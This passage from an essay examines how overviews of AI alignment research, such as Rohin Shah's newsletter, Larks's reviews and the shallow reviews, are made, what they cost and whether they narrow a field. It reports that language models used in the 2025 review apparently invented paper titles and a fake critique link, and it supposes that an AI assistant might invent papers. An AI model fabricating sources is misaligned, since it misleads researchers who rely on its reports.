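Shah's spreadsheet would have made it possible to test whether the summaries affected research. A researcher could compare the papers the newsletter summarised with similar papers it did not, counting the citations each received from people in other subfields over the next two years. If the newsletter widened researchers' reading, summarised papers should have more of these citations. To measure duplication, the researcher would look for later papers that used much the same method without citing the earlier one. People who did not know which papers had been summarised would judge whether each later team had unwittingly repeated the work.

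Comparing citations of summarised and unsummarised papers introduces selection bias, because Shah chose papers he expected alignment researchers to find useful, and these might have been cited more anyway. Suppose summarised papers average 12 citations from other subfields and the rest average 6. If the summarised papers would have averaged 10 without the newsletter, it added 2 citations per paper, and the simple difference of 6 overstates its effect threefold.

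The same bias could hide a reduction in duplicated work. When an exciting paper comes out, it is more likely that several teams are already pursuing the same idea. Summarised papers might therefore be unknowingly duplicated more often than other papers, even if the newsletter had prevented some duplication.

A better comparison group would be papers that Shah wanted to cover but could not, such as the backlog he reported in August 2019. These had caught his interest, although he presumably covered the most exciting ones first, and new writers may later have covered some of the rest. The Alignment Newsletter also stopped for a few months before July 2022 because Shah was busy and, as he admitted, a bit tired of writing it. Papers from that period were left out for reasons unrelated to their content. A study could compare them with papers from just before the break, though it would have to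 allow for other changes in a fast-growing field.

Each week, Shah could have listed the papers that deserved a summary, summarized a random half and left the rest for six months. This would have removed most of the bias, because the two groups of papers would have differed only by chance, but the newsletter would have been somewhat worse.

Even this might have been too small to detect an effect on duplication. If other teams unwittingly repeat one paper in 20, and a summary prevents a third of those cases, a study would need about 2,250 papers with summaries and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. By 2022 Kirchner and colleagues had found only 2,845 Alignment Forum posts and arXiv preprints in the whole field. The citation test would need far fewer papers, because citations are much more common than repeated projects, but it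 would show only whether people had learned about the work.

A study would therefore also have had to ask people directly. An interviewer could have recorded the plans of 50 research teams at the start of a year, then returned at the end to ask about every project they had dropped, merged or redirected. For each change, the team would say where it had learned the decisive fact and how soon it would probably have learned it otherwise. People misremember such things and may be generous to a newsletter they like, but the interviewer could check their answers against the original plans and dated emails. Teams would also have to admit that some projects had turned out to be redundant, which they might do more readily in a confidential interview than on a public forum.

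## Can a shared overview narrow a field?

If everyone in a field reads the same overview, they may all pick up its mistakes. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah wrote that of the many ways his newsletter could do harm, only an information cascade seemed important enough to consider. In an information cascade, a belief spreads because people copy one another's confidence without each checking the evidence. Shah believed that nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so they might all adopt a belief because it had appeared there, then become far too sure of it because everyone else seemed to believe it too.

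An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose Shah is right 70% of the time about whether a method is promising, and he writes that debate is promising. Five researchers repeat this without looking into debate themselves, and a sixth, who had no opinion, hears all five. If the sixth treats them as independent judges who are each as reliable as Shah, the odds in favour of debate come to (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of almost 99%. But only Shah has made a judgement, so the sixth researcher should be 70% sure.

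Shah was not too worried. His newsletter contained so much that he doubted any single idea could spread widely through it, since some readers would inevitably forget it. The possible exceptions were the big ideas he repeated often. The most obvious was his general opposition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's way of thinking about AI safety, but their approach still seemed quite common among researchers after a year of the newsletter. He would also have been very surprised if established researchers had adopted a whole outlook only because their colleagues held it, though he thought they might give their colleagues' views too much weight.

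The example is only moderately reassuring, because most researchers had probably formed an opinion of Bostrom and Yudkowsky before they saw the newsletter. A cascade is more likely on questions where readers have no view of their own, such as whether a subfield they don't work in is worth following.

Shah made a similar point when a reader told him the risk was very low. The reader argued that nobody could mistake Shah's opinions for those of a paper's authors, and that people in this field were unusually alert to cascades. Shah replied that people often agree uncritically with journalists, even though they know they are reading journalism. Most of those people are not experts, but he worried that researchers might not be critical enough when they read about areas other than their own. He seems to have found the field's alertness the most reassuring point, though he was not confident that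 it was enough.

The same reader noted that agreement is not always a bad sign. If nothing in the newsletter became widely accepted, either the field was failing to settle its questions or the newsletter was leaving out the ideas that deserved acceptance.

### What the safeguards cost

Labelling the opinions helped because readers could see which claims were only Shah's. Extra writers could help more. The reader who thought the risk was low expected that two contributors publishing different opinions of the same paper would probably end any cascade about it, and would also remind people to judge other papers for themselves. But this safeguard weakened because by 2021 most of the contributors had stopped writing and Shah was choosing articles partly by how well they fitted his own views.

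Another reader suggested a yearly or quarterly summary of the most important papers, partly to see whether Shah still thought highly of them a year later. Shah said he might write one every 25 issues, which would also help him check how stable his opinions were. A public list of papers he had changed his mind about would have helped readers decide how much to trust his praise for new ones.

Shah also kept strong criticism out of the public issues, partly because his bad impressions of papers often improved after he talked to their authors. So many people read the newsletter that an unfair dismissal could have started a cascade of its own. He preferred to describe views he disagreed with as well as he could, and he did not want to alienate people.

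He acknowledged two drawbacks of this rule. He was more likely to leave readers with a false impression, because he was not saying everything he believed. He was also giving up public disagreement, which he considered one of the main ways researchers discover where they are confused and combine what they know. He thought the second drawback was acceptable because he could still disagree with people on the Alignment Forum, by email, in person and in the version of the newsletter for CHAI. But outsiders could see only his disagreements on the Forum, and they had the fewest other ways to find out that he thought a paper was badly wrong.

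The rule also could not stop the whole field from overrating a bad paper, though it could stop the field from dismissing a good one because of Shah. If the public issues contained praise and mild doubts but no strong objections, a reader could not tell a paper Shah found slightly disappointing from one he thought was seriously mistaken. Readers also had less reason to argue back, and their corrections might have stopped a mistaken belief from spreading.

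### Four researchers and two treatments

People who share only honest evidence, and reason correctly from it, can still mislead one another. Zollman illustrates this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D. They can use a well-understood old treatment or a new one that may be better or worse. Each has a different estimate of the probability that the new treatment is better, and each uses the treatment they think is best. C and D try the new one, while A and B stay with the old.

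Suppose the new treatment really is better, but C and D both happen to get slightly discouraging results. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each discouraging result therefore multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two-thirds. D starts at 0.66, which is odds of about 1.94 to 1. D's own result lowers the odds to 1.29, and C's lowers them again to 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46. The table gives the same calculation for everyone:

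| Researcher | Treatment used | Belief at the start | After own result only | After hearing both results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | Old | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | New | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| D | New | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

After they share their results, all four have less than 0.5 confidence in the new treatment, so nobody uses it in the next round. They learn nothing about the new treatment from further work with the old one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two discouraging results in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

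If D had not heard about C's result, D would have stayed at 0.56 and run a second experiment. That experiment would have had a 60% chance of an encouraging result, which would have brought D back to 0.66 and kept someone in the group testing the better treatment.

To find out how general this is, Zollman simulated groups of researchers with a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998. The researchers start with random beliefs. In every round, each tries the method they think is better, then revises their belief based on their own results and those of colleagues whose results they can see. A run ends when everybody has given up on the new method, or when everybody is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

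Zollman first compared three arrangements. In the cycle, the researchers form a ring and each sees only two neighbours. The wheel is the same ring, except that one member sees everyone and everyone sees that member. In the complete network, everyone sees everyone. Over 10,000 runs for each group size, groups in the cycle found the better method most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network. But groups in the complete network were by far the fastest.

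A newsletter that reports everyone's results to everyone moves a field towards the complete network. When Zollman tested every possible network of three to six people, the share of possible connections that existed mattered most, and groups with fewer connections were more reliable. Whether some people had more connections than others had no relation to success. In this model, ten newsletter writers who each reported all the results would be no safer than one, even though a single writer's bad luck or bad judgement would reach everyone. Having ten writers would still help against a cascade of opinions, which is a separate problem.

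Sparse networks do better because unlucky results reach fewer people. After disappointing results, about four times as many people switched methods in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still trying the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody trying it a round later. Good results also spread more slowly in a sparse network, which is why these groups took so long. A group risks settling on the worse method only when the better one is new, because if the old method is better, the group always ends up using it.

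### How hard does the problem have to be?

Zollman believed that the three networks ranked in the same order whatever the difference between the two methods. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a much wider range of settings and found that the advantage of sharing less disappeared in many cases.

In the original simulations, the old method succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Detecting such a small difference takes a lot of evidence, so runs of bad luck are common. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage fell below 2% when the new method succeeded 51% of the time. At 52.5% or more, both kinds of network did equally well because they nearly always found the better method.

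Large groups also gained little from sharing less, since they collected so much evidence in each round. With 100 researchers and the original tiny difference between the methods, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and the cycle found it in all of them. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle took 1,977. For researchers who think they may have only a few years before AI becomes dangerous, a gain of less than one percentage point in reliability would be far too small to justify taking almost a hundred times as long.

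In this model, sharing less helps only when there are few researchers, each round produces little evidence and the methods differ little in quality. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that these are odd conditions for withholding data. They suggest that the group could instead share all its data and include some stubborn or curious people who keep trying the unpopular method, or require a certain amount of evidence before anyone gives up on it. In a related model where researchers often try the method they think is worse, well-connected groups do better than sparsely connected ones.

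Alignment seems to fit the difficult case in some ways, since many agendas have only a handful of people and it is hard to tell which are working. But in the model, everyone agrees on what counts as a success and can count successes. Nobody can run 1,000 trials to test whether a training method keeps a superintelligent system under control, and researchers who see the same result may draw opposite conclusions, as they did about training on human feedback. Two discouraging experiments are therefore less likely to persuade everyone to abandon an agenda. Without a shared way to count successes, people also depend more on one another's opinions, so a cascade may be a greater danger in alignment than the one Zollman described.

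*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) describes a model closer to a cascade. Its scientists also learn from evidence but, other things being equal, prefer to do what their neighbours do. The group can split permanently into camps with different beliefs and practices. Pressure to conform could therefore divide alignment researchers rather than bring them all to the same agenda, particularly if each camp mostly reads its own members' work.

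By late 2026 the interpretability teams at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. They may well have been right, but if their disappointing results were partly bad luck, the field needs someone to keep trying. An overview can help by listing the people who still work on complete explanations, however few, so that a funder who wants to keep the option open can find them.

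### What happens to papers after a review

The models do not show whether real overviews concentrate attention. In *Creative Destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) studied this using 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 scientific journals between 1990 and 2016. They counted only articles in the Annual Reviews journals as reviews. These journals invite experts to sum up a topic.

A typical paper gets most of its citations around its fifth year and is cited less after that. McMahan and McFarland therefore estimated the usual rise and fall in citations for each paper in a large sample, then checked whether citations departed from that pattern after a review cited the paper. They excluded citations by the reviews themselves and adjusted for differences between journals and for how closely each paper resembled those that reviews tend to cite.

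An average paper received about 11% fewer citations in each year after a review first mentioned it. Among the papers that reviews had cited, the median loss was nearly 40% per review. About 30% of papers gained citations, but only around one in eight of those more than doubled their citations.

The main reason papers lose citations after a review covers them seems to be that later authors cite the review instead. A paper can therefore lose citations while people continue to use its results. This is bad for an author whose career depends on citations, but it does not by itself mean the field has narrowed.

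McMahan and McFarland also examined which papers later authors cited together. They compared about 6,500 Annual Reviews articles with similar articles in other journals, looking at the seven years before and after each one. Before a review, the papers on a topic tended to form small, close-knit clusters with a few links between them. Afterward, the clusters loosened and more of the links ran through a few central papers. These papers had often already connected several clusters before the review.

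For example, a 1997 review covered models that combine climate science with economics and politics. Afterwards, researchers cited papers from these different areas together more often. But the cluster of papers purely on climate modelling thinned out, and those papers were more likely to be cited with the new central papers than with one another. The review helped people see the topic as a whole but somewhat weakened the specialists' own discussion.

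These changes were small. The average distance between papers shrank by about 0.11 standard deviations more than in the comparison group, and clustering fell by about 0.07 more. Many of the comparison articles were also reviews, so the figures describe the extra effect of a particularly authoritative review, and the effect of having any review could be larger. The study measures what people cited, which may differ from what they chose to work on.

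The loss of citations probably applies less well to alignment, because someone who finds a paper through a newsletter will normally cite the paper. The change in structure could apply better, because Annual Reviews often cover young topics made up of scattered groups, and alignment was much like that. Alignment also had no standard journal, so a popular overview had few competitors even though nobody had officially invited its author to write it.

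More selective overviews should also concentrate attention more. Shah's highlights and Larks's 2016 list of the five most valuable pieces of research pointed all their readers to the same few papers. The 2025 shallow review has about 800 links, so its readers have much less reason to settle on the same ones. But selective overviews are more useful to people with little time, so it would be hard to avoid the risk of narrowing the field entirely without making them less useful.

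Attention can also narrow when there is too much to read. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that when a field publishes very many papers, its most-cited works become harder to displace, because it is hard for new papers to get noticed unless they build on famous ones. Alignment is still small by comparison, but it is growing quickly. An overview that highlights good work by unknown researchers could counteract this tendency, if its writer reads beyond the famous names.

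### When researchers ignore the evidence

An overview can narrow a field only if people absorb it. In medicine, researchers have often ignored evidence they could easily have looked up.

In 2005 Fergusson and colleagues published an analysis of trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during and after surgery. As *Redundant trials can be prevented* explains, they used cumulative meta-analysis, which adds trials one at a time in order of date and recalculates the combined result after each to show when the answer became clear. By 2005 there were reports of 64 trials. According to Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin*, researchers had kept running new ones long after there was strong evidence that the drug substantially reduced the need for blood transfusions.

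The trial reports rarely cited this evidence. Between 1987 and 2002, the share of relevant earlier reports that a new report cited fell from a high of 33% to 10%. Only 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest trial, which was 28 times the size of the median trial. None cited the systematic reviews of 1994 and 1997, which had already collected the trials.

The percentage falls partly because there are more earlier trials to cite. An author who cites two of six has cited 33%, while one who cites five of 50 has cited more trials but only 10% of the total. Failing to cite the systematic reviews is harder to excuse, because citing one would have taken a single line.

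Rosén (2009), in *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses*, found that the largest study in a later meta-analysis, with 1,784 patients, was not a randomised trial. This was probably the same study, so some authors may have had a good reason not to cite it. Rosén also found that none of the randomised trials was big enough to detect a difference in deaths. Eventually a large trial ended early because more patients died on aprotinin than on the alternative drugs, and aprotinin left the world market in October 2007. That decision is disputed too, as in Hébert, Fergusson and colleagues (2014), *Regulatory decisions pertaining to aprotinin may be putting patients at risk*.

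So the trials had settled aprotinin's effect on transfusions but not on deaths. Researchers kept running small trials that could settle only the effect on transfusions, when a few large ones might have settled the effect on deaths. A map that listed aprotinin as "well studied" would not have shown them this. Similarly, an agenda map needs to record which questions about a method researchers have answered, because many papers can study the same method and all leave the same question open.

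By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had established that streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, reduced deaths after a heart attack. Another 25 trials then enrolled 34,542 patients and hardly changed the estimate of its effect.

Robinson and Goodman (2011), in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, measured how often trial reports cite earlier trials of the same treatment. They used 227 meta-analyses, each combining at least four trials, to identify 1,523 trials from 1963 to 2004. For each trial, they counted how many of the earlier ones its report cited, excluding any published within the previous year.

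Science News' *Citation amnesia* reported on figures from this research that Robinson presented at a conference: on average, trials cited about 21% of their predecessors. Of 1,101 papers that could have cited at least five earlier trials, 46% cited one or none.

The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) made the fair objection that meta-analysts include as many studies as they can, while researchers running a trial might not consider all of them relevant. Authors can also know about a trial without citing it. But neither point easily explains why some papers cited almost nothing.

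Alignment researchers might do better than this because their field is so much smaller. The teams working on sparse autoencoders in 2023 cited one another within weeks, but they were working on the same method at the same time. Someone looking for a three-year-old forum post on a related idea under another name will find it harder than a doctor who can search for "aprotinin". Alignment also lacks agreed methods and outcomes, which makes it harder to say which earlier work a paper should have cited, so nobody could easily repeat Robinson and Goodman's count for the field.

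The medical studies make a field-wide cascade seem less likely, since many researchers do not take in even the evidence closest to their own work. But a short verdict may spread much further than the evidence for it. For example, Leech suggested in 2023, with low confidence, that interpretability had enough researchers. People can easily repeat that to a friend, perhaps without mentioning the low confidence, but they are much less likely to pass on a list of 30 papers. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens in alignment. If it does, an overview could make researchers' opinions more similar without teaching them more about one another's work.

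Funders could encourage people to use the details in a shared overview. For example, they could ask applicants to name the closest projects in the latest shallow review and explain what their own would add. That would take an applicant an hour or two, and a reviewer could check the answer.

### Does a long list look like progress?

An overview can also mislead people about the state of the whole field. The commenter who objected to the length of the shallow reviews worried about this. A donor who takes a long list for a sign of progress might decide that the problem is being handled well and give elsewhere. A student might assume the list already contains every idea worth trying.

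Near the top of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, the authors replied by defending the review but called it "an exercise in quantity" and left readers to judge whether each piece of work actually helped. They did link to one researcher's opinion of which work that year was best for his purposes.

They also said that some entries were not solutions. For example, they described the search for strange behaviour in existing models as "not an agenda, an input". They quoted Grietzer and Jha, who list six things that people mean by "alignment", from preventing AI systems from taking over to making them good at solving the problems people give them. There could be a long list of papers about the last of these and almost no progress on the first.

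This is a reasonable answer for someone who starts at the top, but the authors expected most people to search for what they needed. Someone who goes straight to an entry may never see the warning. Some entries could also make an agenda look stronger than it is. Several, including one on the mathematics of how models predict text, list critiques as "not found". This could mean that the idea has survived scrutiny, that nobody has bothered to criticise it, or that the reviewers missed the criticism in the hour or so they spent on the entry.

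If the list had not been published, people would have judged progress from whatever they happened to hear about, which would probably have favoured the largest companies. A small change to the template would address more of the objection than withholding the list. Each entry has a theory of change and the year's outputs, but no field for how far those outputs have brought the theory closer to working. The reviewers could not have judged this themselves in an hour, but they could have asked the researchers what result would count as success and whether anyone had achieved it, and printed the answer even if it was "no".

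## Who can keep such an overview up to date?

In the newsletter's first year, Rohin Shah spent 15 to 20 hours on a typical issue and 700 to 800 hours in total, about 40% of a full-time working year. He would have done roughly half of that reading and summarising anyway, so the newsletter added 300 to 400 hours to his work. Larks wrote his reviews in the time left over from a job outside the field, and neither he nor Shah found anyone to take over.

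### Why the newsletter and the Larks reviews stopped

The writers Shah recruited in 2019 got the newsletter back to a weekly schedule, but by April 2021 most of them had stopped contributing. Up to then, he had published 145 issues in about 156 weeks. Over the next 42 weeks he published 26, missing more than one week in three.

After issue 171, in January 2022, no issue appeared for over five months. In issue 172, on 5 July, Shah apologised for the gap and wrote that he intended to continue but could not realistically commit to a weekly schedule. That issue consisted of notices, many of them job advertisements, that he thought he should have sent earlier and whose deadlines had not yet passed. Issue 173 followed on 21 July, and its first highlight was DeepMind's paper on the language model Gopher, by then seven months old. This was the last regular issue, though Shah does not seem to have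 announced an end to the newsletter.

The newsletter would have been hard to hand to someone else because, by 2021, Shah was choosing papers by how well they fitted his own view of alignment. A successor could have kept the name and the spreadsheet, but could not have applied Shah's view when choosing papers.

Larks wrote in the 2021 review, his last, that he had more ground to cover each year and less time to do it, and that he was spending more of that time collecting scattered information and less on analysis. He considered taking on a diligent research assistant for the next edition to email organisations, check their websites and fill in the spreadsheet. The Centre for Effective Altruism had once briefly shown interest in the idea, and he thought he might find funding. One reader agreed that the review would be a great project for an assistant. No 2022 edition appeared, and Larks does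 not seem to have explained why in public.

Some of the collecting was avoidable. Larks was constantly shocked by how many organisations did useful research and then failed to put it on their own websites. Several times he found incorrect information there. An organisation can list its own papers in an hour. If it doesn't, every outsider who makes an overview has to search for them.

An assistant would have spared Larks that work, but he would still have had to read the papers and decide which organisations deserved money. The numbers of papers and organisations were both growing.

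### How a team made the 2025 review

The shallow reviews have lasted longer partly because a team shares the work and has funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the December 2025 edition. That edition lists about 70 agendas and 800 links, and its draft ran to about 80 pages. Readers can also use a spreadsheet or a searchable public website, and the team published its data and code.

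The team started by collecting links by hand. At around 300, with the list growing fast, it decided to write software to help. The *Methodology* page of the review's website describes a process with roughly these steps:

1. Gather every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and every paper by about 120 safety researchers. Academics sometimes say "steerability" where others say "alignment", so this catches some work that a search for the usual word would miss. Add all Alignment Forum posts, all LessWrong posts about AI, and links from conferences and a year of Twitter.
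2. Have language models extract the details of each item, discard those that look irrelevant and suggest an agenda for the rest.
3. Go through what remains by hand, reclassify it and add what the software missed.
4. Divide the agendas among the team and spend about two hours on each.
5. Ask 10 friends who work in AI safety to review the whole draft, then ask 50 technical researchers for a quick look at the parts they know best.

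The team gave the models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. Even so, the automated searches missed many things, and the models' first attempt at filtering systematically left out relevant work. The team therefore set the filter to let doubtful items through, so people had to check far more of them. The repository holds about 3,300 candidate links, while the methods page gives "2000+" for the raw collection, so the team kept between a fifth and two-fifths of what it gathered.

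With about 11 links per agenda, two hours comes to little more than 10 minutes per link, including the time to write the entry.

The team also narrowed what it recorded. It dropped each agenda's funding figures, which had caused trouble in earlier editions. It used only public information, whereas Leech and Stag had drawn partly on private correspondence in 2023. It tried to include earlier-stage ideas, but admitted that it mostly captured work already clear enough to write a paper about. These limits make a large list easier to maintain, but less useful for spotting overlaps between unpublished projects.

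More people checked the draft than in the previous year. The team thanks 34 people by name, up from 14 in 2024, and many of them run or work on agendas in the review. The team also contacted people behind most of the agendas that seemed to have produced nothing, in case it had missed something.

### Papers that did not exist

These checks still missed some strange errors. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has an entry on AE Studio, a company that looks for promising alignment ideas that others have overlooked. Someone at AE Studio commented under the review that all three papers in the entry were listed under invented titles, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment". The links led to real AE Studio papers, but nobody had published a paper under any of those titles. The entry also listed a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", that did not seem to exist.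 Its web address contained "example-critique", the sort of placeholder a language model writes when it has no real link to give.

The commenter thought the titles were plausible blends of themes from AE Studio's work, supplied the correct ones, and wondered how many other entries had the same problem. The authors corrected the titles and removed the fake critique, apparently without replying to the comment. The entry's critiques field is now blank.

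Another reader asked how much of the post AI had written. Tomáš Gavenčiak, one of the authors, replied in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* that the team had written the review entirely by itself, and pointed to the methods section for how it had used language models. His answer is compatible with the false titles, because the team used models to extract details and for some of the final formatting, and a model could have made up a title at either stage. The authors do not seem to have said publicly what went wrong.

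Other errors remained after the correction. In the spring of 2026, the entry on synthetic data still credited a paper on "inoculation prompting", a way of training models, to Said Boulite and colleagues, while the entry on inoculation prompting credited it to Nevan Wichers and colleagues. The synthetic data entry also listed Wichers among the researchers but not Boulite, so Boulite's name is probably the mistake. A paper on getting models to label their own training data was likewise credited to two different lead authors. The entry on attacking models to find their weaknesses gave a total of 57 outputs, but at least two of them appeared twice.

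A reader who wrote to Boulite about inoculation prompting would probably be writing to the wrong person. Funders can run into a similar but smaller problem. Some entries list the same foundation as Open Philanthropy and others as Coefficient Giving, so a search for either name finds only part of what it supports.

Mistakes like these take little work to find. At one minute per link, a person could open all 800 and compare the titles and authors in about 13 hours. A script could do most of this checking without a language model, by fetching each title and flagging mismatches.

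### How many hours does each format take?

Only some of these overviews come with a record of how long they took. The estimate for Larks assumes that he spent half an hour on each of 150 papers and two hours on each of the 31 organisations. The estimate for 2025 uses the team's own figure of two hours per entry, and assumes one minute to sort each candidate link, three hours for each friend who read the draft and half an hour for each specialist.

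| Overview | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Newsletter, first year | 50 issues × 15 hours | 750 |
| Larks's 2021 review | (150 × 0.5) + (31 × 2) | about 140 |
| Larsen and Lifland's 2022 overview | Larsen and Lifland's own figure | about 75 |
| Shallow review, 2024 | Budget for the cheapest version | 80 |
| Shallow review, 2025 | (70 × 2) + (3,300 ÷ 60) + (10 × 3) + (50 × 0.5) | 250 |

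The figure for 2025 is probably too low, because it leaves out the software, the website and a separate editorial of about 6,000 words. If each candidate link took three minutes instead of one, that would add 110 hours. The 2024 figure comes from a plan, and the project raised more money than the plan required.

Still, the newsletter almost certainly took the most time. Leech's cheapest plan for 2024 implied a price of $100 an hour. At that rate, Shah's first year would have cost $75,000, while the 2025 team's share of the work, excluding the unpaid readers, would have cost about $20,000. Nobody had to raise $75,000, because Shah was a doctoral student who wanted to read most of the papers anyway. That made the newsletter possible, but it also left no budget to hire a replacement when his interests changed.

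The hours also produced different results. A year of the newsletter gave readers around 50 reports while the papers were still new, often with a considered opinion, whereas a shallow review gives them a single overview of the whole field that starts to go out of date as soon as it is published.

### What exists in late 2026

When a reader offered to help with future editions of the 2025 review, one of the authors replied that the team was thinking of updating it in real time instead of once a year, and would talk "once we've recovered". The team does not seem to have started real-time updates, since the website's methods page still gives November 2025 as the end of the period covered.

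Leech still described the review as an annual project in a CV from July 2026. No 2026 edition appears to be out yet, but the last two came out in December, so it is not late.

The 250 hours for the 2025 edition would average about five hours a week over a year. Someone would also have to revisit old entries to see whether people had left or a project had changed direction. Spending 15 minutes on each of 70 agendas every three months would add 70 hours a year, bringing the total to about six hours a week. One part-time employee could do that. The harder part is that the work never stops, which is why Shah gave up. An annual review lets a tired team rest for most of the year and a funder decide each time whether to pay again.

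The work would also grow. The team estimates that the field is growing by 20% a year, which would double its size in just under four years. They expect that at some point making the list by hand at this level of detail will no longer be sensible, even with help from language models.

No single newsletter has quite taken over Shah's role. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, publishes the *AI Safety Newsletter*, which had reached issue 74 by June 2026. Hiscott (2026) writes in that issue that the newsletter requires no technical background, so it is aimed at a different audience. The 2025 shallow review had funding and its own software, but to find technical papers it still relied partly on lists of links kept by four individuals: Gasteiger, Paleka, Lenz and Zvi Mowshowitz. Four lists are safer than one, because the others continue if somebody stops, but a researcher who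 wants Shah's kind of coverage has to combine them.

The same methods page lists 18 other reviews and directories, including a guide to funders, cards describing organisations and several academic surveys. They have different purposes, but their makers must have looked up many of the same facts, a small example of the duplicated work that maps of the field are supposed to reduce.

Governments have begun to pay for overviews too. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, which first came out in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed, and 30 countries and international organisations backed it. The team planned a second full report for February 2026 and published shorter updates in between, including one in October 2025 on new capabilities and what they meant for risk.

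The other main official synthesis is the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It came out of an international meeting of scientists that Singapore organised in May 2026, and updates a 2025 edition to account for the spread of autonomous AI agents and growing misuse. It is meant to get governments and companies to invest in safety research, so that the research keeps pace with AI's capabilities.

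| | Shallow review | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Who is working on which technical agenda, and what they published | Evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and the risks it poses | Research problems that deserve priority |
| Upkeep | A small team, once a year, with new funding each time | A large international team, with a full report about once a year and shorter updates | A meeting each year and a new edition after it |
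| Checking | 10 readers of the full draft, 50 specialists asked about parts, public comments | More than 100 expert contributors | Discussion among the scientists at the meeting |

The official reports have more secure support and many more experts. A minister or journalist who wants to know whether a risk is real should start with the International AI Safety Report. But neither that report nor the Singapore Consensus is meant to be a directory of projects. The imaginary Berkeley team planning a test for flattery could learn from the Singapore Consensus that the subject matters, but not that a team in Prague had started the same test. Statements of priorities could even make such overlaps more likely, because several teams might take up the same problem without knowing about each other.

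Backing from 30 governments is also a reason to be careful about what a report includes. Such a report can hardly give a paragraph to one person's unpublished research programme, whereas the shallow reviews have an entry for Steve Byrnes. So the official reports are a poor substitute for the amateur reviews, even though they cost far more to produce.

### Does AI remove the bottleneck?

Language models have made some of this work easier. Larks wanted an assistant to search websites and fill in a spreadsheet, and in 2025 software did a good part of that job for the shallow review. Its errors came from that year's models, and newer ones would probably make fewer. A team starting now could probably collect and sort a year's papers in much less time.

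Checking then takes up a larger share of the remaining work. A title is quick to check, but only someone who knows the paper can judge whether a summary is fair. At half an hour each, 800 papers would take 400 hours, more than the whole 2025 review took on the estimate above. A second model could compare each summary with the text and pass only the doubtful cases to people. If it flagged one in ten, they would have 40 hours of reading. This would work only if the second model did not tend to miss the same errors as the first. The team could test this by planting false summaries and counting how many the second model caught.

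The people named in the entries could do much of the checking. If the leader of each agenda spent 15 minutes a year confirming the names, papers and current aim, the whole field would spend under 18 hours a year on it. But they should not have the final say on the critiques, since few people would look for a good argument against their own work.

Judgement is harder to hand over to a model. Shah found that his opinion of a paper usually rose after he had talked to its authors, which suggests that the paper left out some of what he needed to know. Larks had to decide how much a theorem mattered compared with a policy report. A model can give an opinion on such questions in seconds, and the opinion may be good, but there is no agreed answer to check it against. Readers would need a reason to trust it, as they came to trust Shah's opinions after reading his views on papers they knew. They might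 also want to know which company built the model, because the model would be judging that company's safety research along with everyone else's.

Researchers might also stop using shared overviews and instead ask an AI system what others have done on their topic. The answer would be more up to date than an annual review and would fit the question better. It could also help with the field's inconsistent vocabulary, since a model can match a test for "approval-seeking" with a test for flattery that measures much the same thing. For a team about to start a project, this may already be the best way to find published work that overlaps with theirs.

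An AI assistant's private answers are harder to correct, though. When AE Studio pointed out the false titles, the authors fixed the page for everyone who read it afterwards. If a researcher's assistant invents a paper or leaves out a small group in Prague, only that researcher can notice, and the next person to ask may get the same wrong answer.
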